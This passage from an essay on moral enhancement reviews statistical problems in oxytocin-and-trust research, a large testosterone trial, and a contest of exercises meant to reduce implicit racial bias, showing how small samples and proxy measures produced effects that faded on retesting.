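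Kosfeld's oxytocin group was much more likely to hand over money than the placebo group. Each group had only 29 men, according to *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020), which repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. With groups this small, the standard error is 0.26, so the difference had to reach about d = 0.44 to be significant even on a lenient one-sided test, and about 0.53 on the usual two-sided one. If oxytocin were one of the forty invented candidates, the reliability formula would give an expected true effect of about 0.12 for a measured effect of 0.5.

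Few readers discounted the result in this way. McCullough (2013), in *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I*, counted 1,673 citations of the paper by the end of 2013, and Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, report that it became the most cited paper ever published on oxytocin. They also point out that the dose is odd, because 24 units is about 40 micrograms, close to the entire oxytocin content of a human pituitary gland. The spray raises the level in the blood far above normal, but how much reaches the brain is uncertain, so any change in behaviour might come from effects elsewhere in the body.

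### The envelope task

In 2010 Moïra Mikolajczak and colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium reported a far larger effect in a task without money. Sixty men answered questions about their sexual practices and put the answers in an envelope, and the experimenter promised not to look. Each man could leave the envelope open, seal it, or seal it and add sticky tape, and the researchers scored these choices 3, 2 and 1. The oxytocin group averaged 2.53 and the placebo group 1.23, an effect of d = 2.29.

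This looked so dependable that the laboratory decided to use the envelope as a routine check that the spray was working in its other experiments. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 95 men in which the envelope held a form that asked, among other things, for the experimenter's three greatest flaws. The effect was −0.10. Another experiment, with 61 men, used the sexual questionnaire again, and the effect was −0.15. The combined effect was −0.12, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.43 to 0.19. Fourteen participants would have been enough to detect an effect as large as the original.

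The winner's curse cannot account for a fall of this size. The 2010 result lay nearly nine standard errors from zero, whereas the best result from forty candidates with no effect would typically lie about two from zero. Lane and colleagues consider several explanations. The most telling is that the experimenter knew who had taken oxytocin in 2010 but not in either retest. An experimenter who expects one group to be trusting may treat it differently without meaning to.

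The group averages fit this suspicion, though they don't prove it. The oxytocin average fell modestly, from 2.53 in 2010 to 2.13 and 2.06 in the retests, while the placebo average rose from 1.23 to 2.19 and 2.14. Most of the original effect therefore came from a placebo group that taped its envelopes far more often than the later ones did. The retests also took place in a hospital instead of a psychology department, which might have reassured people.

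### What the trials add up to

Gideon Nave and colleagues combined seven experiments in which people received oxytocin before playing the trust game. Lane and colleagues quote the combined effect as d = 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.124 to 0.278, which includes both zero and effects that might matter.

If the true effect is 0.077, a study would need about 2,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 29 per group, even the smallest estimated effect that could pass a one-sided test, 0.44, would be nearly six times the true effect.

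The whole field has the same weakness. Quintana (2020), in *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered to reliably detect (or reject)*, examined 107 studies from 35 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies on one question. The studies covered a wide range of social and mental outcomes in both patients and healthy people. For each study he calculated the power, which is the probability of finding a significant result if the meta-analysis's summary effect was the true one. Average power was 12.2 per cent and median power 7.8 per cent, and power did not improve between 2010 and 2017.

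At a power of 12.2 per cent, every significant estimate is at least 2.5 times the true effect, and the average is about 3.1 times. At the median power of 7.8 per cent, the minimum is 4 times and the average nearly 5. About one significant result in eleven at that power points in the wrong direction. The figures for the Cochrane medical trials were similar, so oxytocin researchers are not unusual.

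These factors are accurate only if the summary effects are. If selective publication inflated those effects, the true power is lower and the exaggeration worse. Quintana looked for such selection in 18 of the meta-analyses and found more significant results than expected in only three, so by that test it wasn't widespread. He also stresses that low-powered studies can't establish that a drug does nothing. None of the 26 meta-analyses that found no significant effect could rule out an effect of 0.1, though 13 could rule out 0.3.

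### The registered replication

Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 paper, then joined Carolyn Declerck and others to test the claim. A journal reviewed their hypothesis and planned analysis before they ran the experiment, so they could not later choose the analysis that gave the best result. They suspected that earlier retests had failed because most had kept the players apart, whereas Kosfeld's volunteers had met one another before playing. Oxytocin might make people respond more to friendly signals, which strangers in separate cubicles don't receive from each other.

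The 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp therefore played under one of two conditions. Some never saw the other players. The rest first sat round a table in groups of eight, filled in questionnaires and could talk if they wished, and then learned that their partner was one of the seven others. Declerck and colleagues had run eleven pilot sessions to work out this procedure. When players introduced themselves by name and shook hands, the average amount sent rose as high as 10.9 out of 12, which left little room for the hormone to increase it. When eight men had to wait together without speaking, the atmosphere was awkward and they sent less. Session averages ranged from 6.9 to 10.9. Much of that variation is chance in groups of about sixteen, but it suggests that the way a trust game is staged can matter a lot.

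Among the men who had met, the oxytocin group sent about 0.14 points less than the placebo group. The uncertainty around this estimate excludes a gain of more than about 0.7 points, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Declerck and colleagues calculated that an experiment with 29 per group has only a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.32, so the 2005 experiment was too small to reliably detect any effect that remains possible in this setting. Among the men who had not met, the oxytocin group sent 0.52 points more, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20). When the researchers compared statistical models of the data, the model without oxytocin did better than the one with it by a factor of 10 to 20. They concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

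### A hint found afterwards

Declerck and colleagues then ran analyses they had not planned. Two weeks before the experiment, every volunteer had filled in a questionnaire about how much he generally trusted people, and the researchers divided the men at the middle score. Among the less trusting men who had not met their partner, those on placebo sent 7.04 points and those on oxytocin sent 1.31 points more, an increase of about 19 per cent (p = 0.039). Among the less trusting men who had met their partner, those on oxytocin sent about 0.7 points less than those on placebo. The more trusting half showed no benefit in either condition.

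There are reasons to take this hint seriously. Trusting men on placebo already sent 9.7 points out of 12, so they had less room to send more. Comparing the two halves is also better evidence than a significant result in one of them, and the halves differ by about 1.8 points, which has a probability of roughly 0.04 under chance. However, Declerck and colleagues had designed the experiment expecting the hormone to work when players met, as players had in 2005, and they found the signal where players did not meet. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, their summary for general readers, they suggest that sitting round a table may have made the men feel less connected. They call the finding unanticipated and advise treating it with caution.

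The caution is necessary because a large experiment offers many subgroups to look at. Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that researchers split the 351 men who had not met at the median of each of seven unrelated traits, such as trust, caution or sociability. That makes fourteen halves, each with about 88 men per treatment. The chance that at least one half shows a significant benefit is about 30 per cent, and the largest of the fourteen effects will average 0.26 standard deviations. This is the winner's curse again, applied to choosing a subgroup instead of a drug. The size of the whole experiment does not prevent it, because each subgroup is a small trial. The possible benefit in the less trusting men is about 0.3 standard deviations, not far above the largest effect expected among fourteen subgroups when the drug does nothing.

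Declerck and colleagues also tested whether autistic traits, sociability, nasal congestion, past nose surgery and discomfort from the spray influenced the effect, and only discomfort made a significant difference. Most of these tests were checks on the main result, not a search for a positive one, but the arithmetic above still applies even when researchers report the tests openly, as they did. Their supplement also shows how the hint would look if the sample contained 10 or 20 per cent more men like those already tested. This adds no evidence, because the imaginary men's answers are drawn from the real men's and are bound to make the pattern look firmer.

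In other oxytocin research, researchers have often responded to a disappointing main result by emphasizing a positive result in a subgroup. Leng and colleagues trace the claim that oxytocin improves people's ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. In the original study, 30 men scored about 27 out of 36 after oxytocin and 26 after placebo. A larger retest with 80 people found no overall effect, but its abstract highlighted that volunteers did slightly better on oxytocin in the first of the two sessions. Leng and colleagues suspect that researchers are reluctant to contradict a famous paper.

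Researchers have reported similar exceptions for trust. Some earlier experimenters reported that oxytocin worked unless there were signs that the partner was unreliable, and others that it worked only after a partner had betrayed the player. Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues (2021) name two more groups in the title of their paper, *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a study in which oxytocin raised donations among people with harder childhoods. Any of these exceptions could be right, since drugs affect people differently. But an exception that researchers find after seeing the data needs its own test on new people, and few get one, though the exception for less trusting men has had two.

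### Two tests of the hint

Kroll and colleagues set out to repeat the 2005 experiment and check the hint at the same time. Like Declerck's team, they fixed the plan in advance. The Dutch register Onderzoek met Mensen lists a target of 220 men aged 18 to 32, half of them on 24 units of oxytocin, and the researchers ended up with 211. In their final report, *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, they found no evidence that oxytocin raised the amount sent, or that its effect depended on how trusting a man was to begin with.

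In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026), including Declerck and Fehr, tested only the type of men in whom the hint had appeared. They registered their hypothesis beforehand, recruited 359 men whose questionnaire scores showed a low disposition to trust, and had them play in complete anonymity. Those on oxytocin sent roughly 15 per cent more than those on placebo, a significant difference.

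| | Kroll and colleagues | Vogt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New participants | 211 men, not selected for trust | 359 men with a low disposition to trust |
| Contact before the game | Conversation in small groups | None |
| Result in the new data | No evidence of an effect, and none that it depends on baseline trust | About 15% more money sent |
| Earlier data added | 321 men from the 2020 replication | 219 low-trusting people |
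| Pooled result | No evidence of an effect in 532 men; any effect is very small | 16.9% more money sent by 578 men |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kroll's men talked in small groups before the game, and in the 2020 data the hint of an effect disappeared when players had met. The 321 men added from the earlier experiment had probably met their partners too, since their number is close to the 326 in that experiment who had. So Kroll and colleagues tested the 2005 claim under conditions close to those of 2005, and their result agrees with the 2020 replication. They barely tested whether oxytocin affects distrustful men who play alone.

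They also had few distrustful men. If oxytocin raised the amount these men sent by a quarter of a standard deviation, a comparison within the less trusting half of 211 men would have about a one in four chance of detecting it. As editor of the plan, Espinosa (2023) raised this problem in *Does oxytocin enhance pro-social behaviors?* and asked the team to calculate its statistical power for the subgroup questions. He also noted that men who chat before playing influence one another, so 211 of them provide less information than 211 independent men.

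The claim that any general effect is very small rests on an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude every effect larger than some limit. Kroll's team had planned a limit of d = 0.33 in either direction. A reviewer objected that this was wide, because the typical summary effect of oxytocin in other research is 0.14 and probably inflated. The test was inconclusive in the team's own sample of 211 men, and only the pooled data excluded effects beyond the limit. The test therefore shows that a laboratory with ordinary resources would struggle to find an effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

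Vogt and colleagues have the more direct evidence on the hint, but their pooled figure needs careful interpretation. It includes 219 men whom the abstract describes only as a previous sample of low-trusting individuals. These men most likely came from the 2020 experiment, where the hint arose. If so, they are in the analysis because they showed an effect, and nobody would have recruited the next 359 participants without it.

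The published figures allow a rough estimate of the bias from pooling. If the increase averaged 16.9 per cent across all 578 men and 15 per cent across the 359 new ones, it must have averaged about 20 per cent across the earlier 219. Even if the hormone did nothing and the new men showed no difference on average, pooling them with the earlier 219 would still give an increase of about 8 per cent, all of it from the chance result that drew attention to the earlier sample. The significance test on the pooled data assumes that both samples are random draws, so it understates the possible role of chance. The 15 per cent from the new men avoids this bias and is the figure to use.

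Discarding the 219 altogether would also waste information, when a researcher could shrink their estimate before combining it with the new one. Kroll's pooling is less exposed to the problem, because the men who had met were the subject of the registered main test in 2020 and were not chosen for their result. But the team knew that the result had been negative when it planned to add them, which may bias the pooled estimate slightly towards zero.

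How far a reader should believe the 15 per cent depends on what they believed before. A hormone with no effect has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a test like this one in the right direction. If the trial had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, someone who previously gave the hint a one in ten chance of being real should now give it a little over 70 per cent. Someone who gave it one in a hundred, after twenty years of failed retests, should now give it about 20 per cent. The drop from about 20 per cent in the earlier sample to 15 per cent in the new one would also be expected if the hint was real but somewhat inflated.

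The sceptics have other points in their favour. The claim has narrowed from people in general to distrustful men who never meet their partner, a setting the original experiment did not have. The team behind the positive result overlaps with the teams that made the first claim and found the hint, and no independent group has repeated the result. In the 2020 data the benefit seemed to grow as trust fell, but Vogt and colleagues found no such pattern among their low-trusting men, so there is no obvious explanation for the boundary between men who respond and men who don't. The range of scores may have been too narrow for the pattern to show.

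The team has also become slightly more careful in its wording. The working paper, *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2025), referred to "individuals" and stated that the effect was uniform among them. The published version refers to men and says the effect may be uniform. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr said the team now has robust evidence of a selective effect. That is a reasonable description of one good trial, but a second trial by another laboratory, in the same kind of men and without any meeting beforehand, would be more useful than further pooling.

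### Whether more trust is a moral improvement

In the 2020 experiment, low-trusting men on placebo sent about 7 of their 12 points. If the effect in distrustful men is real, a 15 per cent increase would average about one euro. Investors in the 2026 game could send only 0, 4, 8 or 12 euros, so this is roughly what would happen if one man in four sent 4 euros more.

The amount sent seems to measure trust reasonably well. In the 2020 experiment, men who scored one standard deviation higher on the trust questionnaire sent about 1.2 points more, while their self-rated willingness to take risks made no difference. This partly answers the worry that a drug might raise the amount sent by making people bolder, although a comparison between men doesn't show what the spray changes in a given man.

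Trust is separate from morality, however. Persson and Savulescu identify the core moral dispositions as altruism and a sense of justice, and trust is neither. Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or weaken the fear of being cheated. Someone whose expectations improve may send more money without caring more about the recipient. By Douglas's test, which asks whether a person ends up with better motives, this would not be moral enhancement.

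There is still a moral case for trust. Every euro an investor sends becomes three, so a distrustful player who keeps his money leaves the pair poorer. Espinosa observes that societies with more trust spend less on supervising contracts and settling disputes. A drug that made distrustful people cooperate might therefore do good even if it didn't change their motives. But the good depends on how trustworthy their partners are, because if the partners were cheats, the drug would transfer money from the people who took it to people who deserved it less.

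The earlier experiments give conflicting evidence on whether people on oxytocin can still tell trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. In one, oxytocin stopped raising trust when there were hints that the partner was unreliable, which seems sensible. In another, volunteers on placebo became suspicious of everyone after one partner betrayed them, while those on oxytocin kept trusting the others. That could be resilience or naivety, depending on whether the others were trustworthy. Both experiments were small, so either result may be due to chance.

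Oxytocin could also make people kinder to some and worse to others. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* cites research in which it promoted cooperation within a group and defensive aggression towards competing outsiders. A hormone with these effects would score well in a trust game between fellow students but badly by the standards of Persson and Savulescu, who already doubted that it would make concern for strangers more equal. So for oxytocin the proxy error may be larger than the sampling error that researchers have focused on for twenty years. Nobody has measured the proxy error, because that would require measuring moral conduct directly alongside the game.

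### A thousand men and testosterone

An experiment that gives the same people several games gets a little closer. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) did this for testosterone, another commonly listed candidate. Earlier experiments had linked the hormone to less trust, more generous offers and more risk-taking, among other changes. Those that found significant effects had 24 to 118 participants, and their findings often conflicted. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, one team reported that testosterone made men less generous and another that it made women more generous.

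Dreber and colleagues gave 500 men a single dose of testosterone gel in the nose and 500 others a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had received which. The researchers tested nine hypotheses and fixed the direction of each in advance, mostly from earlier positive findings. The men played the trust game, the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away. They also chose between gambles, decided whether to compete for pay, and made donations to charity. In the trust game, the researchers recorded both how much investors sent and how much their partners sent back. Sending money back is arguably the more moral act, since the partner has nothing to gain by it.

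The data supported none of the nine hypotheses. The smallest p-value was 0.21, and the researchers had set the significance threshold at 0.005. Investors on testosterone sent 8 cents more out of 10 dollars, although the hypothesis predicted they would send less. The 95 per cent interval rules out a decrease of more than about 24 cents, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The partners returned the same share of the money in both groups. Six of the nine estimates had the predicted sign, against four or five expected by chance, and all were tiny. Saliva samples confirmed that the men had absorbed the hormone, although the gel can drip from nose to mouth and exaggerate the reading.

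In an earlier study, women who believed they had received testosterone made lower offers in the ultimatum game, whether or not they had received it. In the trial, Dreber and colleagues found suggestive evidence of the same effect, at about 20 per cent of its original size.

With 500 men per group, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 even at its strict threshold. It would easily have detected effects as large as the small studies needed for significance. It also tested all nine claims on the same sample under the same rules, so nobody could keep only the hypothesis that did best. The oxytocin evidence, by contrast, came from small trials run one at a time, and each laboratory changed the procedure a little.

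The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one dose, only in men, and only for effects within an hour or so. The result therefore provides little evidence about women or about long-term changes in the hormone. The lack of data on women matters particularly for the trust game, because the earlier finding that testosterone lowers trust came from women. Two other small studies of women found no overall effect but reported that testosterone's effect depended on the relative length of two fingers, which some researchers take as a sign of exposure to the hormone before birth. This is the same kind of claim as the one about distrustful men, and it would need the same kind of test.

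## The contest to reduce implicit racial bias

The testosterone trial tested one candidate against nine hypotheses. In 2014 a group of psychologists published the results of a contest with the opposite design, which compared how well seventeen short exercises lowered people's scores on one test of racial bias. The exercises count as moral enhancers because their designers wanted to make people less prejudiced. Two years later the organisers tested the winners again on new people, both immediately and after a few days. These retests let us see how much of the winners' success was luck and how much came from the measure itself.

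### A test that times people's reactions

Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in 1998. It measures how much faster a person sorts faces and words when White faces share a key with good words and Black faces with bad ones than when the faces swap keys. The score is the difference between the person's average reaction times in the two parts, divided by the standard deviation of their reaction times. A score of zero means no preference. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds with the first pairing and 800 with the second, and has a standard deviation of about 220 milliseconds, scores 0.45. This is close to the average for the contest's control groups.

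Researchers came to treat a lower IAT score as moral progress because many people say they have no racial preference but still answer faster when White faces are paired with good words. A questionnaire can't detect a bias that people hide or don't know about, whereas few people can fake the IAT unless someone explains how. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues also cite evidence linking the scores to negative contact between races, biased medical decisions and discrimination in hiring. Many psychologists thought that automatic associations guide behaviour when people are hurried or inattentive, so changing the associations should change the behaviour. WashU's *Change the bias, change the behavior?* describes this idea as seeming "logical enough".

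The test is less dependable for judging individuals. *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critical post on the Replication Index blog, reports that people's scores on two tests correlate at about 0.4 when the tests are a few hours apart and at 0.22 to 0.30 when they are a few days apart. The lower figures may understate the usual correlation, because they come from the contest's follow-up, where most volunteers had done an exercise meant to change their scores and everyone took a shortened test. This random error does little harm when researchers compare groups, because it averages out over several hundred people. It only makes d smaller, by increasing the standard deviation they divide by.

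### Seventeen entries and a sham

Calvin Lai and Brian Nosek conceived the contest. They recruited volunteers through Project Implicit, a non-profit organisation that also funded the contest. Nosek was an officer of Project Implicit, so the organisers had no obvious motive to discredit the IAT. Research teams submitted short exercises, and an entry could win only if at least 85 per cent of people finished it within five minutes. Many entries failed to meet this requirement. Non-Black American volunteers did one of the exercises online, or none, and then took the IAT. The winner would be the exercise with the average score closest to zero.

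The rules show that the organisers expected some gaming. An exercise could not win if it made unusually many people answer too fast or too carelessly for their scores to count, which ruled out telling people to hit keys at random. It also could not win if unusually many people quit before the test, because driving away the most prejudiced volunteers would have lowered the average score without reducing anyone's bias.

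The organisers also added a sham exercise. They told volunteers how the test works and asked them to slow down when Black faces shared a key with bad words and speed up when White faces did. This presumably didn't change the volunteers' attitudes, so any effect on their scores was proxy error.

After four rounds and 17,021 participants, eight of the seventeen entries had lowered the scores. The strongest, with an effect of d = 0.49 pooled over the rounds, was a second-person story in which a White man assaults the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue. In the runner-up (0.45), volunteers played dodgeball with fair Black teammates against White opponents who cheated. In the third (0.40), volunteers practised the half of the IAT that pairs Black faces with good words. The sham's effect was 0.39, which would have put it fourth.

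The other nine entries had effects between −0.04 and 0.06. They included a game that trained empathy, an exercise in imagining another person's feelings, a list of racial injustices, a video about common humanity and a film clip of exceptional sportsmanship. When one team asked volunteers to write a short essay in favour of treating everyone equally, their scores were slightly worse than the control group's (d = −0.19).

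A parent or teacher would recognise the failed interventions as moral education, while several winners look more like coaching for the test. The only successful appeal to egalitarian values asked people to summarise an argument for multiculturalism, but it ended by telling them to think "Black = Good" during the IAT. An earlier entry by the same psychologist, on racial injustice, lacked that instruction and had no effect. This doesn't prove that the winners only taught people to do well on the test, since five minutes of moral education may be too little to change an automatic association.

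The score also compares two groups, so it falls whether people think better of Black people or worse of White people. Lai and colleagues found that 21 of the 27 successful attempts paired Black people with something good and White people with something bad, compared with 6 of the 27 unsuccessful ones. They note that perhaps nobody should use a method that works by raising hostility to White people.

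### Revising the entries between rounds

After each round, a team could revise its entry, leave it alone or withdraw it. In the first round, only two of thirteen real entries lowered the score significantly. Five of fourteen did in the second round, and eight of eleven did in each of the last two. Withdrawals account for some of this improvement, but many of the entries that stayed in also became more effective at lowering the score.

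The first version of the assault story, for example, had an effect of 0.24. For the second round, the team made the story longer and more violent, and the effect doubled to 0.48. For the third, they added the faces from the test itself, with the Black faces labelled "good" and the White faces "bad", and the effect rose to 0.75. In another entry, volunteers silently promised to respond to a Black face by thinking "good". Its effect rose from 0.19 to 0.32 after the organiser who had entered it gave people a practice run at the IAT beforehand.

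These revisions are mild optimization against a score. The teams knew the measure and changed whatever would improve their results on it, in several cases by making the exercise more like the test. This resembles causal Goodhart, in which people act on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it.

Some of the third-round gains were luck. The eight successful entries had an average effect of 0.50 in that round and 0.36 in the next, and six of the eight fell. One reason is that the shared control group in round three had only 182 people and an average bias score of 0.50, against about 0.43 over the other rounds. An unusually biased control group makes every exercise look better, in this case by about 0.15. The biggest fall, from 0.73 to 0.21, was in an entry that asked volunteers to imagine a post-apocalyptic world with Black friends and White enemies. The control group alone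 can't explain a fall that large. The team had also swapped the faces between the rounds, which may have weakened the exercise.

The organisers included two other measures as a check. In round three, about half the volunteers took a different sorting test, which also covered Asian and Hispanic people. The exercises lowered the White-over-Black score on that test by 31 per cent on average, nearly as much as the 36 per cent on the IAT. This agreement offers little reassurance because the two tests' errors are not independent. Both time how fast people sort faces and words, and the sham changed scores on the second test more than any real exercise did. The other measure was a set of direct questions about racial preference. The pooled effect on the answers was 0.04, and no single exercise changed them consistently.

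### The winners two years later

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested the eight winners and the sham on students in a sequel with the same main title, *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*. The first experiment had 1,021 participants from two universities and the second had 5,295 from seventeen. The paper gives the total as 6,321, five more than the sum of the two samples. The students took the IAT straight after the exercise and again an average of three days later in the first experiment and two days later in the second. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and set a strict significance threshold of 0.01.

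All nine exercises lowered the scores at once, when the researchers pooled the two experiments. None of them met the threshold after the delay.

| Exercise | 2014, at once | 2016, at once | 2016, after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of assault and rescue | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Dodgeball with Black teammates | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Practising half of the IAT | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Promise to think "good" | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
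| Quick responses to Black faces with good words | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Argument for multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Friends and enemies after a nuclear war | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Faces shown with good or bad words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Average of the eight | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Sham (how to fake the test) | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The immediate effects of the eight real exercises hardly changed. They averaged 0.35 on both occasions, and their order was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.91. The formula from the invented trial predicts this. The pooled effects of the seventeen entries of 2014 averaged 0.17, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 and standard errors of roughly 0.05. That gives a reliability of about 0.9, compared with 0.25 for the invented candidates. Pulling each result a tenth of the way towards the average lowers the top entry from 0.49 to 0.46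 and the average of the eight winners from 0.35 to 0.33. This is only a rough estimate, because half of the true effects cluster near zero and so they don't follow a normal curve, but any winner's curse in the pooled figures must have been small.

The exaggeration would have been large for anyone who had looked only at the best single results. The two highest of the real entries' forty-nine results over the four rounds were 0.75 for the assault story and 0.73 for the post-apocalyptic friends and enemies, both from round three. In 2016 the same two exercises had effects of 0.52 and 0.32, drops of nearly a third and more than half. Lai and colleagues avoided most of the exaggeration by testing the entries repeatedly and reporting the pooled effect of all the rounds, including the weak early ones.

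The sham is the exception, since its effect rose from 0.39 to 1.03. Its participants, whom the researchers had told how to cheat, had an average score of −0.16 in the larger experiment. That was the best score of any group in either paper, and it is usually read as a preference for Black people. The effect may have risen because students who received course credit followed the instructions more faithfully than online volunteers did.

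After the delay, the eight real exercises still had a small average effect of 0.06. This could easily be chance, since all eight were compared with the same control group, but the uncertainty range excludes an average lasting effect above about 0.15. The effects had faded before most students came back. Because of a mistake with the emails in the first experiment, 91 students took the second test within an hour of the first, but they were spread over ten groups, which leaves too few in each to show how fast the effects faded.

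In the larger experiment, the scores of students who did no exercise fell from 0.58 before the first session to 0.48 at the end of it, and were still 0.48 days later. People's scores drop as they get used to the IAT. Without this control group, a researcher could have reported a lasting improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation that had nothing to do with the exercises.

Answers to direct questions about racial preference did not change at either time. They were also far more stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the two sessions. The researchers asked about affirmative action in the first experiment, and they asked about people's motivation to avoid prejudice in the second. Neither changed, though the affirmative action items were crude.

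### A failed retest and a failed proxy

The results differ from the oxytocin trials in a way that a simple subtraction makes clear. When a promising first result turns out not to deliver the goal, the shortfall has two parts:

first result − effect on the goal = (first result − retest) + (retest − effect on the goal)

The retest applies the same measure to new people. A large first bracket means the result did not hold up in the retest, which usually points to sampling error or a flaw in the original experiment. If the second bracket is large, the proxy failed.

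For the envelope task, in which men on oxytocin seemed far more willing to trust an experimenter with their secrets, the first bracket is 2.29 − (−0.12) = 2.41. There was then no effect on the proxy left to carry over to the goal. For the assault story, if we take the delayed score as the nearest thing to the goal, the first bracket is 0.49 − 0.52 = −0.03 and the second is 0.52 − 0.07 = 0.45. Averaged over the eight real exercises, the first bracket is about zero and the second about 0.29. With several hundred people per group, the sampling error in each figure is much too small to account for a gap of that size.

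More volunteers could therefore correct the oxytocin result, but with the assault story they would only confirm the 0.5 more precisely.

The delayed score is itself only a proxy, so this subtraction doesn't tell us what the IAT measures. The exercises may have weakened people's bias for an hour, or they may have changed only how people approached the sorting task, as the sham presumably did. The sham's effect vanished as completely as the others, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Either way, a lower score on the day was a poor sign that someone would be less prejudiced by the end of the week, which is the change a moral enhancer is meant to produce.

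Lai and colleagues suggest that a temporary change could be useful if people did the exercise just before a decision where bias might matter, such as a round of job interviews. That would work only if temporarily lowering people's scores also makes them behave better.

### Whether behaviour follows the score

Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, analyzed 492 earlier studies with 87,418 participants. Some of the studies compared an exercise with no exercise, and others compared exercises with each other. The researchers combined both kinds using network meta-analysis. If one study compares A with B and another compares A with C, this method uses both to estimate how B compares with C. The studies covered much more than race, including self-esteem, gender stereotypes and moral identity, according to Lai (2018) in *Experimentally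 Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior*.

The procedures did change implicit measures, the family of tests that includes the IAT. Exercises designed to weaken an association, directly or indirectly, had an average effect of 0.23, and giving people a goal such as appearing unbiased had an effect of 0.29. The researchers found signs that these figures are too high, probably because of the filter described earlier that inflates single results. Non-significant results turned up only about 37 per cent as often as chance alone would predict, which suggests that many stayed unpublished.

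The effects on behaviour were smaller. Only 94 of the 571 separate groups of participants did any behavioural task, and some tasks just asked people what they would do or intended to do. Directly weakening an association changed behaviour by 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.20. Nearly every other kind of procedure had no detectable effect on behaviour. The exception was threat, such as warning people that they might confirm a stereotype. Six such procedures made behaviour more biased by 0.39 on average but left implicit measures almost unchanged.

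The central test was whether the change in the score accounted for the change in behaviour, which the researchers could check in 63 samples. If lower scores led to better behaviour, the procedures should have affected behaviour through the scores, but the researchers found no such effect distinguishable from zero. They found the same for people's answers to direct questions in a larger set of 187 samples. Patrick Forscher concluded in Neuroscience News' *Research questions link between unconscious bias and behavior*, "I don't think this research is ready for application".

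However, a rough calculation shows that the test of the path was weak. Across these studies, implicit measures and behaviour correlate at about 0.09. If the whole correlation is causal, an exercise that lowers the implicit score by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by 0.23 × 0.09, or about 0.02 standard deviations. The 0.09 is probably too low, because noise in the scores hides part of any real link. Dividing by the reliability of the scores corrects for this, and if the reliability is between 0.25 and 0.5, the expected change in behaviour is 0.04 to 0.08. A study would need between 2,000 and 10,000 people per group to detect a change that small, but the average sample in the meta-analysis was about 150 people in total.

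So these studies could easily have missed a real causal link and are weak evidence against one. They are better evidence against the hope behind the contest, because even if the whole correlation is causal and the correction for noise is generous, an exercise of the usual strength would improve behaviour by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

### What defenders of the test can say

Some of the test's defenders also reported the disappointing results. Nosek co-wrote the contest paper, the follow-up and the meta-analysis, and Mahzarin Banaji, another leading researcher on implicit bias, took part in the contest. None of the three papers recommends that people stop using the IAT.

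Implicit measures can be defended as predictors of behaviour. A 2009 meta-analysis by Greenwald and others found that on socially sensitive topics, they correlate with behaviour more strongly than questionnaires do. Forscher and colleagues report this finding but contrast it with two later meta-analyses. In any case, a measure can predict who will discriminate without being a good target for change. Height predicts success at basketball, but standing on a box would not make someone a better player.

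Defenders can also point out that the interventions were slight. Lai himself told Medical Xpress (2019) that the studies in the meta-analysis used brief interventions and mostly university students, and that researchers can't yet tell which of several explanations for the results is right. Only 38 of the 571 samples were measured beyond a single session, and only 17 did an exercise that took more than one session. If people's surroundings constantly teach them to associate White people with good things, we should expect the effect of a five-minute exercise to wear off. On this view, the test may be measuring bias correctly when scores return to their old level.

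This is a reasonable defence of the IAT as a measure of people's present associations, but it implies that an immediate drop in the score is weak evidence of lasting improvement. It also suggests that longer interventions will do better, but the evidence for that is mixed. Lai and colleagues describe an hour-long programme, combining many of the contest's methods, that seemed to reduce implicit racial bias for twelve weeks. Larger repeats did not confirm the benefit, the same problem as with oxytocin.

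They found more encouraging results outside the laboratory. Students who took a semester-long class on prejudice, or who shared a room with someone of another race, showed less implicit bias. But most of these studies measured bias while the experience was still going on, so they can't show whether the reduction lasts. One study did follow up, with sixth-graders who had spent six months learning about the music and culture of Cape Verde. Up to two years later, they were less biased against dark skin than other pupils, on an implicit measure and in what they said.

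## One moral question tested with forty-five experimental designs

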